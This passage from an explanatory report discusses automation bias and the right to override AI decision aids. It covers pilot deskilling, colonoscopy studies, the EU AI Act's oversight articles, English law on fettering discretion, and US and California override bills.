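Pilots usually fly with the automation on, and a decide-first rule would make little sense for a system that adjusts the controls continuously. Airlines can instead have pilots fly without it some of the time, so that they keep the skills needed to notice when it is wrong and take over. These skills matter because pilots can follow automation even when it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

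For years, many airlines encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible because it flies precisely and frees the crew for other tasks. Asiana Airlines had such a policy on July 6, 2013, when its Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye.

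The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an automatic mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers, not realising that the automatic throttle would then stop controlling speed. The instruments showed the speed falling more than 30 knots below the target, but the crew tried to climb away too late. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

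The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, attributed the crew's failure to monitor speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. This resembles an omission error, since the crew missed a problem they expected the automation to prevent. But the pilot also misunderstood how the throttle worked, and the board thought Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had explained it poorly.

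The board found that Asiana's policy stressed full use of automation and did not encourage flying by hand on passenger flights. It recommended more manual flying on passenger flights and in training. It said the pilot might have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had had more practice flying by hand before the last 1,000 feet of an approach. This is a plausible judgement about one accident. The board's statement of probable cause did not name the policy, but it listed inadequate training in visual approaches as a contributing factor.

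The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already begun to change its advice. In January 2013, six months before the crash, it reported an increase in manual handling errors in a safety alert to operators. It warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The FAA asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when workload was low, and to use automation when workload was high or a procedure required precision.

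The FAA issued another alert on manual flying in 2017, and in November 2022 it published a longer advisory circular on manual flying, monitoring and managing automation. All three documents are recommendations that leave each airline to decide how often its pilots should fly by hand. No trial has shown what frequency is enough.

The type of practice seems to matter. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even when they seldom practised doing so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these skills to catch an automated system's mistakes, and steering by hand while following computed guidance may not preserve them.

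### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Doctors may lose skills in the same way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

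The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall is worrying, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. In the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI's help, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before. Loss of skill cannot easily explain that, unless the AI was of little help. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have worked less carefully in general.

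If the AI did cause the decline, the result also weakens the case for rules requiring unaided practice. Doctors performed almost half of the later colonoscopies without the AI, far more than any likely practice rule would require. Working unaided may not prevent such a decline if people pay less attention when the aid is off. A better rule might include feedback, for example by running the AI on a recording afterwards and showing the doctor what it found.

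An aid can still influence people after it is removed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. A session without the aid can reveal such errors only if someone checks the answers against the correct ones.

### Bans and discouragement

A complete ban prevents staff from following the aid's wrong advice, but it does not teach them to recognise bad advice. In the meal experiment, people without AI avoided its mistakes but did worse overall. A ban makes sense if the aid performs worse than the staff, or if its mistakes are much more harmful than theirs.

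Telling staff to ignore advice they can still see is weaker than a ban. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people took the AI's judgements into account even when told to ignore them. An organisation that does not want advice to affect a decision should hide it from the staff who decide.

Stigma can reduce use without making it more selective, as it did among Almog's freelance workers. Lower pay for accepted answers had a similar effect in the photograph experiment. People who expect disapproval may also hide their use of AI. In four experiments published in 2025, Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people judged colleagues to be lazier and less competent if they used AI. Participants expected such judgements and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues about using it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and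 KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. The survey did not test whether bans caused this, and some of these employees may have had no rule against using AI.

Concealed use is harder to supervise than open use, because a reviewer who does not know that a report came from a chatbot has no reason to look for a chatbot's typical mistakes. Concealed use can also defeat a decide-first rule, because an employee with a chatbot on their phone can consult it before recording a supposedly independent judgement. If the official aid then makes the same error, its advice may seem to confirm that judgement.

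## Laws and contracts on the right to override

Employers can tighten or drop most of the rules described so far at will. A few laws and union contracts now limit that freedom. Some give staff the power to override an automated aid, and others would stop managers from punishing staff who override one.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight requirements to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, prioritises emergency calls or forms part of a certified medical device. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot, and it may not cover simple software that only applies rules written by people.

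Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
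- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A provider could meet much of this with a clear manual and an override button. But the button is of little use to a care manager who may lose their job for departing from the software's estimate too often. The employer, not the provider, sets the target for how closely care managers must follow the estimate.

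Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for employers and other organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The requirement for authority bears most directly on workplace rules. A hard stop that only a distant manager can lift would be difficult to reconcile with this requirement if it blocks the assigned overseer.

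However, the Act lets the deployer choose the overseer. A hospital might name its doctors as the overseers of an alert system and still require nurses, who receive the alerts, to act on every one. Compliance would then depend on whether a doctor could realistically step in before the nurse had to act.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that its awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can hardly confirm that staff remained aware of the bias, only that they attended a course on it. Awareness also has a limited effect, since Skitka's crews still followed many wrong instructions after learning about both kinds of error.

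Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate checks should work better than having two people monitor together, as Skitka's crews did, if neither person sees the other's answer.

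None of these duties applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

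| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or emergency calls | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Under the last of these rules, a private employer could buy a system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never be subject to either article. The amending law, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also softens an existing duty. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

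An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may limit use mandates sooner. It restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By similar reasoning, if an employer makes staff follow a score, their decisions may count as automated even though a person formally makes them. Such automated decisions are lawful only in limited circumstances.

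### Fettering discretion

In England and other common-law countries, public bodies must also obey a rule much older than AI, which is that when a statute gives an official a choice, the official has to make it. A body that follows a policy so rigidly that it will not consider exceptions "fetters its discretion", and a court can cancel the resulting decision.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry could give grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges accepted that officials who handle many similar applications may follow a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, as long as they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry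 won because it had listened to the company.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, decided the same year, the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who refuses a benefit only because software scored the applicant as high-risk may be in the same position.

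Courts have not yet worked out in detail how these principles apply to decision aids, but the cases suggest which workplace rules may be unlawful. An instruction to follow the score unless there is a good reason not to is probably lawful. English courts expect officials to follow a published policy on the same terms, which protects people from arbitrary treatment. Asking for a written reason or a supervisor's approval before departing from the score is also compatible with the rule if the supervisor really considers the case. An instruction never to depart from the score is incompatible with the rule unless the statute itself makes the score binding.

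An adherence target is harder to classify because it permits some exceptions. Suppose that benefits officers must agree with the software in 95 of every 100 cases, and that one officer has already made five exceptions. If the officer refuses to consider a sixth applicant's new evidence to stay within the target, the applicant loses because of five other people's cases. That looks like a fetter on the officer's discretion, but the applicant would have to find out about the target to prove it.

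This rule only partly remedies automation bias. It targets policies that keep officials from considering a different decision, so an official who reads the file too quickly and sincerely agrees with the software has not broken it. The rule does not bind most private employers. An applicant who wins usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the old one.

### The federal Right to Override Act

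American proposals concentrate on health care and on what managers may do to staff who override.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect for staff who override |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (federal) | Introduced in October 2025, not law | Would ban punishment and restrict the sharing of override records |
| AB 2575 (California) | Vetoed on September 30, 2026 | Would have banned retaliation for overriding or following advice |
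| AB 1979 (California) | Signed | Facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement |
| Allegheny General Hospital nurses' contract | In force until October 13, 2029 | Includes an agreement to protect clinical judgement |

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Right to Override Act on October 9, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

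The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require health care employers to let professionals override AI promptly whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to obey the law. Employers would also have to train professionals in when and how to override AI, and set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to meet every quarter and review the policy.

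The bill would bar employers from punishing anyone for an override that meets these conditions. It counts a poor appraisal, a worse schedule or a lost chance to work from home as punishment. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for a repeated one, and staff could sue. The bill would also protect professionals who decide on coverage for health insurers, so it would restrict targets like the one that naviHealth's former employees described.

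In the cost model, such a law removes the penalty for overriding but doesn't change the user's loss from following wrong advice, so it encourages people both to check the advice and to act on what they find. It has no effect where overriding already carried no penalty.

The bill would also prohibit employers from sharing override data about an identifiable professional or small group, except to inform patients or for legal proceedings. This responds to the sort of pressure that Allegheny County's call screeners felt when analysts discussed their overrides every month. But the bill does not define sharing, so it is unclear whether a nurse's own manager could see the figures. If the manager could not, the hospital would find it harder to discover whose overrides help patients and whose harm them. Among bail judges, for example, only about a tenth overrode well. The bill does let employers review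 how well the AI performs.

Professionals could still face malpractice claims over care they provided by overriding. This limit is reasonable, since a patient harmed by a careless override deserves a remedy, but it means the law would remove only the risk that comes from the employer.

### California's veto and the law it kept

Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. She told Capitol Weekly that health workers who follow the machine "get blamed", while those who override it risk retaliation. The California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation sponsored the bill.

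California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) sets out the bill as the committee proposed to amend it in April. It had three main parts:

- Health facilities would have to tell staff how each decision aid works, what its known limits are, and that they may override it.
- Employers could not retaliate against a worker "based solely" on overriding an aid or relying on one.
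- If an aid harmed a patient, the company that developed it or the hospital that deployed it could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it.

In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. For example, a developer might admit that its software recommended a dangerous dose but argue that the nurse's failure to reject it was a superseding cause. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, and AB 2575 would also have barred them from shifting all the blame to the clinician. They could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault. The bill's clause would have given hospitals a reason to buy accurate aids and make overriding practical, because they could no longer have used a worker's formal right to override as a complete defence.

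Protecting staff who rely on an aid is riskier than protecting those who override one, because it can weaken their incentive to check the advice. In the cost model, suppose that one piece of advice in ten is wrong, overriding carries a charge of 4, and a user who follows wrong advice loses 10. The user will then spend at most 0.6 on a check. A law that removes the charge but also shields the user from blame for following advice encourages checking only if the loss from following wrong advice stays above 6. If that loss falls to 4, the user will spend at most 0.4. The April text reduced this danger by stating that workers must still meet the standard of care and use independent judgement. The committee had also removed an earlier declaration that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on approved technology.

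A coalition including the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It argued that the rules would burden long-established tools such as basic medication alerts and take clinicians' time away from patients. Technology groups worried about a ban on tools that "replace or limit" professional judgement, because software that screens X-rays for tumours arguably does that already. The committee's amendments deleted the ban and narrowed the definition of a decision aid, but opposition continued. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* says the bill would have prevented a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

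Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner, who handles workers' complaints, would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. Newsom did not discuss the liability clause.

Deciding whether a hospital retaliated against a nurse or disciplined her for a dangerous mistake requires judging whether her override was clinically reasonable. The objection is therefore a reason to involve clinical experts, such as the boards that license doctors and nurses, but it does not show that staff need no protection. The federal bill would face the same problem because it gives retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor.

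Newsom signed AB 1979. As Bihorac describes it, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent professional judgement when a decision aid informs care, and bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed professionals. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law as letting doctors "make the final call".

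AB 1979 could matter a good deal if regulators decide that reasonable steps include a quick way to override and enough time to use it. A hospital might instead argue that a sentence in its policy manual is enough. The duty falls on the facility. Without AB 2575, a nurse who is punished for overriding has to rely on whatever protection other laws provide. Another law Newsom signed at the same time gives some indirect help by prohibiting employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone.

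### The Allegheny General contract

Unions can get similar terms by bargaining. On October 26, 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. Their union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there. The agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The nurses had voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike, mainly over staffing levels.

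A nurse with too many patients has little time to check an alert, so a staffing ratio may prevent as much automation bias as a clause about judgement. The judgement clause's effect depends on details such as whether a nurse needs a doctor's permission to set aside an alert, and who settles the dispute if the hospital later disagrees.

A contract has some advantages over a statute. Union contracts usually let staff take a dispute to an independent arbitrator chosen by both sides, which could partly answer Newsom's objection about expertise. The parties can also write rules for a particular system and change them at the next negotiation. But a contract covers only one employer's unionised staff, and it expires.

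Employers do not always resist such terms. Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions spent more than 150 hours discussing AI in small groups. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) reports that their views differed somewhat, but they broadly agreed that human decision-making authority and professional judgement were essential. UC Davis and one of its nurses disagreed over whether she could refuse a sepsis protocol, which suggests that such details are worth writing down.

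### How jurors judge clinicians who follow or reject advice

Even a clinician whose employer cannot punish an override has to think about being sued. Under American malpractice law, clinicians are generally liable for harm caused by care worse than a competent colleague would provide. An AI's recommendation may influence what jurors think was reasonable, though it doesn't set the legal standard.

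For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to read about and judge a physician whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

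In this experiment, liability gave physicians a reason to follow conventional advice and no clear reason to reject unconventional advice. By contrast, Price, Gerke and Cohen had argued from legal doctrine in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that physicians are safest when they provide standard care, and so have reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That would encourage them to underuse AI when it detects something the usual approach misses. Both accounts can be partly right, because a lawyer advising a hospital may be more cautious than jurors are.

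In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if the radiologist had not used AI. The pattern was similar for the lung cancer.

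A radiologist who knows this has a strong reason to act on every flag, even a doubtful one, which could increase commission errors. Radiologists get much less protection when the AI also misses the problem, since jurors were not significantly more lenient in that case than when there was no AI. Fear of liability should therefore encourage omission errors less than commission errors.

The researchers also told some participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient after a missed flag then fell from about 73% to 49%, but in the cancer case it hardly changed. A hospital that records how often its aid is wrong may therefore help staff defend a reasonable override, though not reliably.

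All of these participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Clinicians' beliefs about liability may affect automation bias more than what jurors would actually decide, but these experiments did not measure whether those beliefs change clinicians' decisions.

### Whether a right to override reduces the bias

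*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and challenges legislators' frequent assumption that a person who is allowed to override an aid will catch its mistakes. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion to override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

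Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to wrong advice, reject right advice, and struggle to tell which is which. Green also argues that the policies make the problem worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt flawed software. An agency can answer complaints about a poor algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame when the algorithm fails.

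Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) supports Green's criticism of people's abilities. In a prediction task, 292 people chose whether to take recommendations from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and they were seven percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its recommendations. But allowing adjustments also made the final predictions less accurate, because people were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations than better ones.

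If the same pattern held in a workplace, giving staff a right to override the aid would make them more willing to use it but no better at correcting it. Managers might take that willingness as a sign that the safeguard was working.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. In one of the experiments, about 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 68% did when they could change each one by up to two points on a 100-point scale. People who could make changes performed better overall because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were. This does not show that they changed the right forecasts, and staff who already have to use an aid would gain less in this way.

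Neither experiment closely resembles work in a hospital or a benefits office. The participants had no professional training and no patient or case file to examine, so they had little way to tell which recommendations were bad. Allegheny County's screeners, who had the caller's account and the family's records, did intervene more often when the displayed score was wrong.

This difference suggests the best reply to Green, which is that staff need authority to correct errors, even though authority alone is not enough. A person who spots a mistake but is not allowed to act on it cannot prevent any harm. The example below assumes that an aid makes 10 errors and shows how many of them staff would correct.

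| | Staff notice 1 of the 10 errors | Staff notice 8 of the 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can act on a fifth of the errors they notice | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Staff can act on every error they notice | 1 | 8 |

Full authority prevents less than one additional error if staff rarely notice mistakes, but more than six if they usually do. Better training or more time achieves little if staff cannot act on what they find. A study that gives people authority or information, but not both, will therefore find almost no benefit.

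A legal right to override does not always lead people to use it. Polish job-centre clerks almost never used their power to change the software's result, as one would expect where the law grants authority but the workplace provides neither time nor support. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists two common wrong assumptions: that operators have the authority to decide, and that they have proper means of overriding a system. Both can be false in practice even where the law grants a right to override.

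The reply also does not answer Green's point about excuses. An agency can cite a right to override as proof of safety even if no one can use it well, just as it can cite a notice that staff are responsible. Green's demand for evidence would address this without removing the right. Article 26 of the AI Act could support a similar demand, because it requires deployers to give overseers competence and support as well as authority. A regulator could ask a deployer to plant known errors in the aid's output and show how many the overseers catch.
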